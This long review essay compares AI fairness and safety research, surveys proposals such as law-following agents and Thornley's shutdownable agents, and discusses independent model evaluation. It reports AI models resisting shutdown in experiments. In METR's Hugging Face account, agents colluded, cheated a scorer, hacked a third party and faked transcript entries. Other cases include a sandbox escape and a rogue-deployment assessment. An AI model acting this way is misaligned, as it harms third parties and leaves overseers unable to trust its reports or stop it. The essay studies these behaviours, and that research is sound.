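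Much fairness research is also about narrow systems that sort people into categories. Silva and Oduro found 883 papers on how systems allocate things such as loans and jobs. Another 690 dealt with stereotypes and social bias, including in language models. Chouldechova's formula requires a yes-or-no prediction, an outcome that someone can check later, and agreed groups of people. Often none of these exist when a general-purpose assistant writes code or gives advice.

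Critics who put loss of control first therefore think fixing present harms alone would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, according to Bristow and colleagues, who trace much of the disagreement to different estimates of probability. People concerned with alignment generally think developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics tend to think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. Someone who holds the first view and expects such agents soon will see fairness research as a distraction, even if all its results are correct.

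Roytburg and Miller describe a more practical complaint, that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague for an engineer to act on. This seems unfair as a criticism of the work on error rates, which is more exact than most alignment research. It applies better to studies of whose interests a system serves, where the finding may be that developers should consult people they have ignored.

The objection about evasion is sound, but most conference papers on safety don't address systems that hide their intentions either. Of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data, 14 were mainly about scheming and deception and 2 were about control, which means keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. Adding dangerous capabilities and biological risk brings the total to only 28, or 1.3 percent. However, specialists publish much of this work outside conferences, and some interpretability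 research could help to detect deception.

### Safety in the broad sense

Some researchers avoid the comparison by defining safety more broadly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and argued that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. They wrote that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude people who work on it for other reasons and put off anyone who doubts predictions of such risk.

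Their sample ranges from the mathematics of systems that accept correction to InstructGPT and the 2018 tests of saliency maps. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk. Fairness was not one of the eight. This may be because they searched for papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and many fairness papers contain none of them.

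The review shows that people have long done serious work under the name of safety without thinking about extinction, but it doesn't show that this work would help with very capable systems. Its search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth in safety papers on frontier models.

### Do the two communities use each other's work?

Safety researchers seldom discuss fairness research, though one might expect them to if it helped much with advanced AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* used a language model to score the full text of about 3,500 ethics and safety papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers were disengaged from the other field. Of the rest, 72 acknowledged it but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. Safety papers were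 more likely than ethics papers to attempt a connection and less likely to attack.

These figures measure discussion better than they measure use. A safety paper that borrowed an auditing method without comment would score low, because the scale gives little credit for borrowing only a method. A system card that reported tests for both bias and loss of control but never mentioned the relationship between the fields would also score low. The study also found that the two sides share concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

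Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence, though they accept that co-authorship misses ideas people pick up by reading. In their network, each step links two people who have written a paper together. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The two groups are somewhat further apart than chance would explain.

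Their claim that the connection depends on a handful of people is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure was still 53 percent with shuffled labels. Most of this concentration would exist in any network where a few professors write papers with many people, whatever they work on.

Silva and Oduro's data suggests that safety researchers have more opportunity to encounter ideas from ethics than the reverse. About two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences that also published nearly all safety papers, while only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. But few safety abstracts show signs of influence from ethics. Just 8.8 percent use its vocabulary, and 11 percent mention harm to people or social groups.

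Roytburg and Miller suggest bringing the fields together through shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks and to satisfy a fairness criterion across groups. Safety researchers who built one would soon need the fairness literature to decide which criterion to use and what to give up for it.

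## What do philosophy, law and other accounts of values add?

Fairness research can show that a developer has asked for incompatible things. Some philosophers, lawyers and economists ask the more basic question of whether developers are describing the task in the right terms. Most alignment methods treat what people want as a quantity to estimate and maximise. If that is a mistake, more experiments will only bring systems closer to the wrong target, and one better concept could contribute more than many experiments. But concepts are easy to propose and often hard to judge until someone builds something with them.

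### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest version of this argument. Its four authors worked at MIT, Berkeley, University College London and Cambridge. They criticise assumptions they call "preferentist": that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that aligning a system means satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

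RLHF relies on the first assumption. Its formula for predicting which answer someone will choose is a special case of a more general model, in which the chance of choosing an option c is proportional to:

e^(b × U(c))

U(c) is how much the person expects to value option c, and b measures how reliably they choose the option they expect to value most. They choose at random if b is 0 and almost always choose that option if b is very large.

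Choices alone don't reveal U. If we reverse the signs of both b and U, the two minus signs cancel and every prediction stays the same. The same record of choices therefore fits both a person who usually gets what they want and a person who reliably picks what they want least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like the second. Developers can assume that b is positive, but they need further assumptions to correct for subtler errors, such as people's tendency to misjudge small probabilities.

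A single score also works only if people can rank all their options. Someone choosing between a career in medicine and one in music may think neither is better, and may still think so if doctors' pay rises slightly. A single score can't represent this, because if the two careers scored equally, any improvement to one would give it the higher score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people often construct a preference from their reasons and values when they have to choose, so the preference may not be the best thing for a system to learn.

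They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role. A pupil may prefer a tutoring program that gives away the answers, for example, but a good tutor should often withhold them. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and different systems could have different ones.

A critic can object that the standards of a role still have to come from human judgements, and that people who disagree about what they want will often disagree about what a good assistant should do. A critic can also object that a developer could ask people to compare answers by those standards and then train on the comparisons exactly as before. This second objection is less serious than it seems, because asking people a different question would change what the model learns.

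### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from a problem that economists and lawyers have studied for decades. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was at Berkeley and OpenAI. His mother, Gillian Hadfield, taught law and economics at the University of Southern California, and both belonged to CHAI. In a panel discussion, *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), she said she came to the subject through "reverse nepotism", because her son was working on it as a graduate student.

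When one person hires another, the ideal contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Reward functions are incomplete in the same way, because designers can't think of every situation, some things would take too much work to specify, and others are impossible to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so researchers should plan for them.

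The economics of contracts suggests that it can be better to reward a measurable goal less when other goals can't be measured. If a school pays teachers for higher test scores but can't measure creative problem-solving, the teachers have a reason to spend less time on creative problem-solving and more on raising scores. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary. The developer of a self-driving car can easily reward speed but not the courtesy that keeps traffic moving, and might get a better driver by rewarding speed less. Measuring one goal more accurately can make the overall result worse if the other goals remain unmeasured.

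Their main argument, however, comes from law. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker will walk around it, even if her contract doesn't mention vases either. Courts and customs supply the missing term, and she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can consult these outside norms too.

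They think programming a community's norms into the system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase, but those patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them.

The strongest objection is that knowing a norm is different from acting on it. The worker has wages, a reputation and a conscience, and the robot has none of these. Current language models can easily explain why a worker should avoid the vase, so knowing the norm is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2018. Motivation is still a problem, and the analogy with contracts helps less with that.

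Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of good alignment, because a badly aligned system loses more, by its own measure, than a well-aligned one when a person overrules it. But they point out that a system could fake this sign by asking only when it expected to lose little from the answer.

### AI agents that obey the law

Law is the most explicit set of outside norms, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it directly. Three of the four authors worked at the Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit, one of them also at Cambridge, and the fourth worked at Yale. They consider future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, including crimes such as extortion. An agent loyal only to its user would help with those crimes. They call such agents "AI henchmen" and worry most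 about governments using them, because human government employees sometimes refuse illegal orders.

Their remedy is to design agents that refuse to break the law for anyone, at least in high-stakes work. Older proposals translated a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. They would also place legal duties on the agents themselves. Holding developers and users liable is useful too, but it works badly where the law gives officials immunity. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter article, argues that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it power.

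O'Keefe had published an earlier version on a forum, where a commenter on *Law-Following AI 1* objected that the law was unnecessary because an AI that follows human preferences will comply with any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that he wanted AI to follow some defined set of rules, not every law, and that at least one such set seemed likely to be worth the trouble. The later article has a better reply. An agent that perfectly satisfies its user's preferences will break a good law whenever the user wants it to, so the objection holds only if the agent is aligned with people in general, which nobody knows how to ensure.

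It is harder to establish whether training can make an agent obey the law reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) usefully examines the proposal's technical feasibility separately from its legal basis. A legislature can create a duty, but an agent that hides what it is doing can still violate it. Reliable obedience matters for safety in the narrow sense, because an AI system that tried to escape human control would probably have to break laws against hacking or fraud. A system that reliably obeyed those laws would be much safer, but getting it to do so is a large part of the alignment problem.

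### Combining conflicting judgements

Someone also has to decide what a role or a norm requires when people disagree. Social choice theory, which belongs to both economics and philosophy, studies rules for combining their judgements. Suppose three people rank three ways for an assistant to handle a sensitive question:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
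| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every option loses to another by a majority, so there is no majority favourite. A reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons would average away this disagreement. It would give all three options the same score and predict that each option in a pair has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, although people divide two to one on every pair.

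Like the proofs about fairness, results of this kind show which requirements conflict but not which to give up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly conclude from the work of the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen that society can't derive a coherent goal from individual preferences alone, so it has to make collective judgements about values that will leave some people dissatisfied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people may have an incentive to misreport their preferences if a system will combine them. Social choice theory, whose computational branch Critch rated highly, probably helps most with choosing a procedure.

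### An agent with no preference about when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a proposal that requires much less agreement about values. He began this work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and is now at MIT. In an earlier paper, he argued that philosophers and decision theorists were well placed to help with the shutdown problem, because he expected the solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) sets out the conditions he favours.

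Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, since it can usually get more of what it wants that way. Developers could try to make the agent exactly indifferent between stopping early and stopping late, but this indifference is fragile if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning roughly that whenever it prefers neither of two options, it values them exactly equally. A slight improvement to either the shorter or the longer run would then make the agent prefer that one.

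Thornley's solution is to make the preferences incomplete, as in the choice between medicine and music. In his own example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley would train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

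Suppose an agent cares about making paperclips. It will have 1 paperclip if it stops after an hour, but it could use some of its materials to postpone shutdown and have 2 after two hours. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would use the materials to postpone shutdown. Thornley's agent has no preference between the two outcomes because the runs differ in length, so the extra paperclip gives it no reason to do the same.

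However, it has no reason to refuse either, and an agent that chooses at random will sometimes accept. Thornley replies that a capable agent in the real world can never be certain when it will stop. Its actions only change the odds, so Thornley adds the condition that an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. If an ice cream shop spun a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you had no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

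Thornley illustrates the effect with these numbers, restated here in hours:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping after one hour | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of stopping after two hours | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips if it stops after one hour | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it stops after two hours | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown means the agent makes one fewer paperclip in the first hour but is much more likely to run for longer. An ordinary maximiser compares the average number of paperclips from each option, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips if it runs for one hour (1 against 0) or two (3 against 2), so it always allows shutdown, though its goal is still useless to people.

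The result requires that, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that is at least as good for the agent at every possible length of run and better at one. Suppose that resisting also gave the agent access to faster machines, so that it made 6 paperclips in two hours instead of 2. Resisting would then be worse for a short run and better for a long one. Under a stronger rule that Thornley derives, the agent adds up the values for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Resisting gets 0 + 6 = 6 and allowing shutdown gets 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists, unless it can get the machines without resisting. The proposal therefore removes one motive for resisting shutdown but not every motive.

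Some critics think that incomplete preferences make an agent easy to exploit. Someone holding mint ice cream with chips might swap it for pistachio, having no preference between them, and then swap the pistachio for plain mint. Each trade seems acceptable, but they end up with something worse than they started with. A capable agent might notice this danger and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley answers that the agent can instead prevent such losses by sticking to a plan, such as never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written during a MATS programme in 2023, offers supporting theorems. Some philosophers call such planning irrational, but this objection matters little to an engineer if the planning works.

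### Training agents this way

A commenter on Thornley's forum post *The Shutdown Problem* doubted that anyone could give an AI preferences like these. Thornley's team has since tried. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*). Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then worked with neural networks and a language model (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*). Most of the researchers were at universities, including Oxford, University College London, Imperial College London and MIT.

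The method lowers an agent's reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. In each grid, the agent can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for each coin is multiplied by:

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k)

Here i is the number of the current round, k is the number of lengths available, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses the short length again and about 1.11 if it chooses the long one. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible in the time it has.

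Cullen and colleagues tested the neural networks on 200 grids not seen in training. The networks collected about 75 percent of the coins available for the length they had chosen, which was 11 or 18 percent more than networks with ordinary rewards, depending on the training algorithm. They also chose between lengths fairly randomly, scoring 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 means an even split between two lengths. The language model scored 0.96, but it only had to pick one of five written options.

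A harder test is whether a model will give something up to influence its shutdown, which Thornley's theory rules out. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a forum post about this research, reports that training reduced the average probability of this from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The improvement is encouraging because this kind of task was new to the models. But the theory predicts a probability of zero, and an off switch is a weak safeguard if an agent will make sacrifices to interfere with it about a quarter of the time.

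### What does it cost, and is it necessary?

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the strongest case against the proposal. He argues first that the proposal imposes a "safety tax". In one grid, an agent can collect one coin in the time it has, or press a button to get more time and collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 2 coins, while Thornley's agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5, and the gap could grow without limit.

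Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, because it counts only the coins available for the run length the agent chose. They use it because an agent that did well on total coins would have to prefer longer runs. Thornley can add that advanced agents will face uncertainty and won't choose their run lengths at random. That answers the coin example but not the whole objection, because an agent that never gives up anything to change its chance of stopping also won't give up anything for a repair whose only benefit is to keep it running, even if its owner would want the repair.

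Thorstad also objects that Thornley's argument for the difficulty of shutdown leaves out the effect of asking an agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would like to keep what it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about harm will then want to stop. Hadfield-Menell and others used this idea in an earlier solution, where the agent is uncertain about people's goals and treats their instructions as evidence of those goals.

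This is a good reason to doubt that every capable agent will resist shutdown. But Thornley presents his proposal as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to align an agent and to make it averse to resisting. An agent that cares only about paperclips would learn from the request that people were worried, but would carry on anyway. So the two philosophers disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce an agent that indifferent to people.

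The experiments so far don't settle this. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of cases. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent or less for two of them, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful depended on the task, so the results are little evidence about catastrophes. They show that a model's response to an ordinary request can depend heavily on the wording.

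### Have developers used these ideas?

Thornley's work is the best-documented example of philosophy being put into practice. He took the idea of incomplete preferences from decision theory, derived conditions for an agent to meet, and helped turn them into a training method that other researchers can test. He is also a corresponding author of *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work to see whether the agents stop. But people who helped develop the idea ran most of these tests, and the tests don't show that any company trains its products this way.

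For law-following AI, the evidence of influence on companies is weaker. O'Keefe and colleagues report that frontier developers already instruct their agents to follow the law. The companies were doing so before the article appeared, so it can't have been the cause, though O'Keefe's earlier posts might have contributed. Company lawyers would probably have suggested such instructions anyway. The article has had a clearer effect on academics. More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields met to discuss the idea in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues also see support for the idea in policy proposals, though these are not yet law.

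There is less evidence that the other two proposals have had influence outside research. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which also bases alignment on agreement between people, cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, but a citation is weak evidence of influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complained in 2024 that most alignment practice did not reflect years of criticism of preferences. However, Thornley credits them with noticing that his conditions could be useful for more than shutdown, wherever developers want an agent to have preferences within each context but none between contexts.

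Companies now publish specifications and constitutions that describe how their models should behave. These documents resemble the role-specific standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend but, as with RLHF, only drafts or other internal records would show where the companies got the idea.

Hiring may be a more important route. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by Gavin Leech and colleagues, lists a team at Anthropic that works on Claude's character under Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy. It also lists the philosophers Joseph Carlsmith and Ben Levinstein among the company's safety staff. Philosophers on staff can affect a model's training without publishing anything, and their work counts as the company's even though universities trained them.

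Few people are developing these ideas. Leech and colleagues estimate that some of these lines of research have about 5 to 10 full-time equivalents, compared with more than 500 for the teams that adjust models by repeatedly training on their outputs. They spent about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough, but the difference is too large for haste to explain. With so few people involved, we can also learn very little about philosophy and law from counts of people and conference papers. For example, a count of machine-learning papers would miss O'Keefe and colleagues' article in the *Fordham Law Review*.

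## What can companies, nonprofits and universities each do that the others cannot?

A philosopher needs little more than time and good colleagues to work out conditions for a shutdownable agent. But finding out how an unreleased model behaves requires access to it, which its developer controls. Computing power, engineers and speed also affect what a group can study, though money can buy most of those. Universities have other advantages, whose value depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives and how much research AI can do itself.

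### Testing models before release

Company staff can study a model throughout its development, including versions the public never sees. They publish many of their results in system cards. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's cards now run to about 60 pages and contain a large amount of the company's public safety work.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, experts tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI reported that Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that contains a malicious web page, and ran commands on the computer. The company concluded that Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company then isolated such models more strictly and required an alignment evaluation before internal use. An outsider with the public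 version would encounter safeguards against these attacks and couldn't inspect the company's internal precautions.

Governments can check what developers report about their own models. For example, Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute had run the same kind of cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the biggest improvement was on simulated attacks with many steps.

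One of these simulations is a 32-step break-in to a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these figures don't show how often the models would succeed against a real company.

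Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release. When the nonprofit Epoch AI examined whether people were exaggerating the model's abilities, it had to compile public evidence, much of it from organisations with better access. Epoch could compare and criticise existing results, but UK AISI could run a new test when those results left a question open.

Giving more people this kind of access has risks. During a routine cyber evaluation, UK AISI found an agent acting outside the limits of its test. According to IT Brief UK, the institute responded by restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can stop such actions as they happen. A university testing the same models would need similar precautions, and few computer science departments have had reason to develop them.

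### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

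A design mistake made some of the test's tasks impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful hack. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

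As far as METR could tell, the scorer made no such check. Some agents nevertheless developed ways to fake entries in their own transcripts, and METR found small fakes in roughly 7 percent of those it evaluated. Hugging Face's records could show when agents entered its systems, but not why. METR could investigate their reasons because OpenAI shared the agents' reasoning, though it did not share everything:

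| What METR had | What METR lacked or agreed not to investigate |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning | Any way to run the main model involved |
| 1.2 million entries from the message board | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How the behaviour arose in training |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without its cyber filters, to analyse the data | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate |

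OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. Readers cannot verify this, but METR did make a serious effort to check the data. On its first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After METR complained of gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. METR then traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

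The investigation needed a lot of computing power as well as access. OpenAI let METR use about $400,000 worth of its models for free, enough to pay the stipend of a doctoral student on a Future of Life Institute fellowship for ten years. OpenAI also raised the amount of text METR could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute. Even so, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that its staff took some time to notice.

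### What access costs

OpenAI probably invited METR partly because they had worked together before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. No one could have reached that conclusion by testing public models alone, because it also depended on how the companies monitored their agents.

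To get the companies to take part, METR let any of them withdraw without the public finding out. It also admits that its need for good relationships affected its judgement. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. While writing about Hugging Face, its staff worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

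METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for access. A reader of the risk report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does, which seems right as long as access is voluntary. According to The Decoder, METR's response is to call for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. These might take weeks or months and would need much deeper access than OpenAI gave.

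A professor who studies public models can publish without a company's permission. This independence is valuable, but it would not have let the professor find out why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Work that conferences miss

Little of this work appears in conference proceedings. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 conference study, only 5 were on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Only 2 were on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

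Some researchers do work on these subjects. Arb Research lists a model welfare team at Anthropic and an Anthropic paper that tests lie detectors on "a diverse suite of dishonest models". The conference study may also have undercounted such work because it gave each paper a single topic. If a paper used a misaligned model to test an interpretability method, the study might have counted it only as interpretability.

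Some groups have little reason to submit their work to a conference. A system card has to come out with its model, and a report on a security incident is most useful within weeks. Reviewers might also want a general result when a government needs to know about one particular model. Because these groups have few conference papers, academics who mainly read those papers will see little of this research. The low counts don't measure the quality of the unpublished or self-published work, since most of it has not gone through the same review.

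### Publication review at OpenAI

Companies also decide what their researchers can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff formed an "enormous apparatus" that searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was correct. He said this influenced which projects people started, because they didn't want to spend months on something they might not be allowed to release. A former OpenAI researcher also said claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

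These accounts are anonymous, and Transformer doesn't give examples of papers that OpenAI blocked. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspected that this would be harder now. OpenAI has published some very unflattering results, such as Astra's cyber rating. But a company can be open about dangers that make its model look powerful and still discourage research that makes its safety methods look weak. Counting rejected papers would miss any such projects that researchers avoided from the start.

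Universities rarely review their professors' papers in this way. They also let researchers follow an idea for years, as the group at the University of Texas did with TAMER. They employ lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who can question how engineers have framed a problem. But academics are not completely independent, since some receive most of their money from one philanthropy and others work part-time for an AI company.

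Transformer suggests that peer review, credentials and long training also earn scientists public trust, citing a Pew survey in which a large majority of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The survey asked about scientists in general, so it doesn't show that people would trust a professor over a company scientist on AI. A government might still reasonably want someone with no stake in the product to check a company's claims.

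### Insularity among nonprofits

Nonprofits avoid most corporate review, but critics say too many of their members know and agree with one another. Safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share funders, offices and friends. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hiring this way saves time but makes it harder for someone with an unfamiliar view to join.

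Many nonprofit researchers rarely submit papers to academic conferences. In 2023, David Krueger summarised the reasons they had given him: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Many post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead, where comments can be quick and detailed. But most commenters share basic assumptions, and the Alignment Forum's moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member.

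Conference review is not a very reliable alternative. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier. So nonprofits lose less by skipping conferences than it might seem. They most need criticism from people who don't already agree with them, which they could also get by paying outside experts to review their work.

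### Lessons from a Chimp

The best-known example of such criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). It compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Herb Terrace of Columbia University later recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

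Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar faults. It often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

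They illustrate the lack of controls with a thought experiment. If someone tells a model to recommend dessert A but also that dessert B is better, no one would be alarmed when it sometimes recommends B. If the conflicting instructions are to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, the same inconsistency sounds like resistance to human control. Researchers would have to run both versions to find out whether models treat shutdown differently.

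Summerfield and colleagues also blame the community. They say most of the papers have overlapping authors from a small, close-knit group whose members already believed that very powerful AI might arrive soon. This creates a risk of groupthink, even if their concern is sincere.

Defenders of the research can point out that some of the criticised papers included warnings about their limits. One called its result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often the behaviour would occur. Anecdotes can be useful when the aim is to find out whether something is possible. Specialists have also run some of the missing controls, as Google DeepMind did when it tested clearer shutdown instructions. Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise the field for sharing its data and code, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

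Part of the critique doesn't apply to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody designed it to make agents look deceptive, and METR counted how many took part instead of relying on a few transcripts. But the agents were trying to get a good score on a hacking test with impossible tasks, not secretly pursuing a goal of their own. METR also writes about agents' "excitement" and beliefs, and Summerfield and colleagues think researchers should justify such language.

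All twelve authors listed UK AISI, rather than a university, as their affiliation, though the critique is sometimes used to argue for academia because it asks for ordinary scientific standards. A government institute that works closely with AI companies and nonprofits can evidently still criticise them in public.

### How much time is left

Whether speed matters more than independence or long training depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. Company leaders expect to fully automate AI research by dates ranging from mid-2027 to 2035, according to Arb Research's 2025 review. A doctoral student who starts in 2026 and takes five years will finish in 2031. Hilton told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

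METR agreed the terms of its investigation with OpenAI on July 29, started work that evening and published on August 26. A university group could have worked at this pace with experienced staff who were free to drop everything else, but professors have to teach, and students need projects that will still count towards a dissertation.

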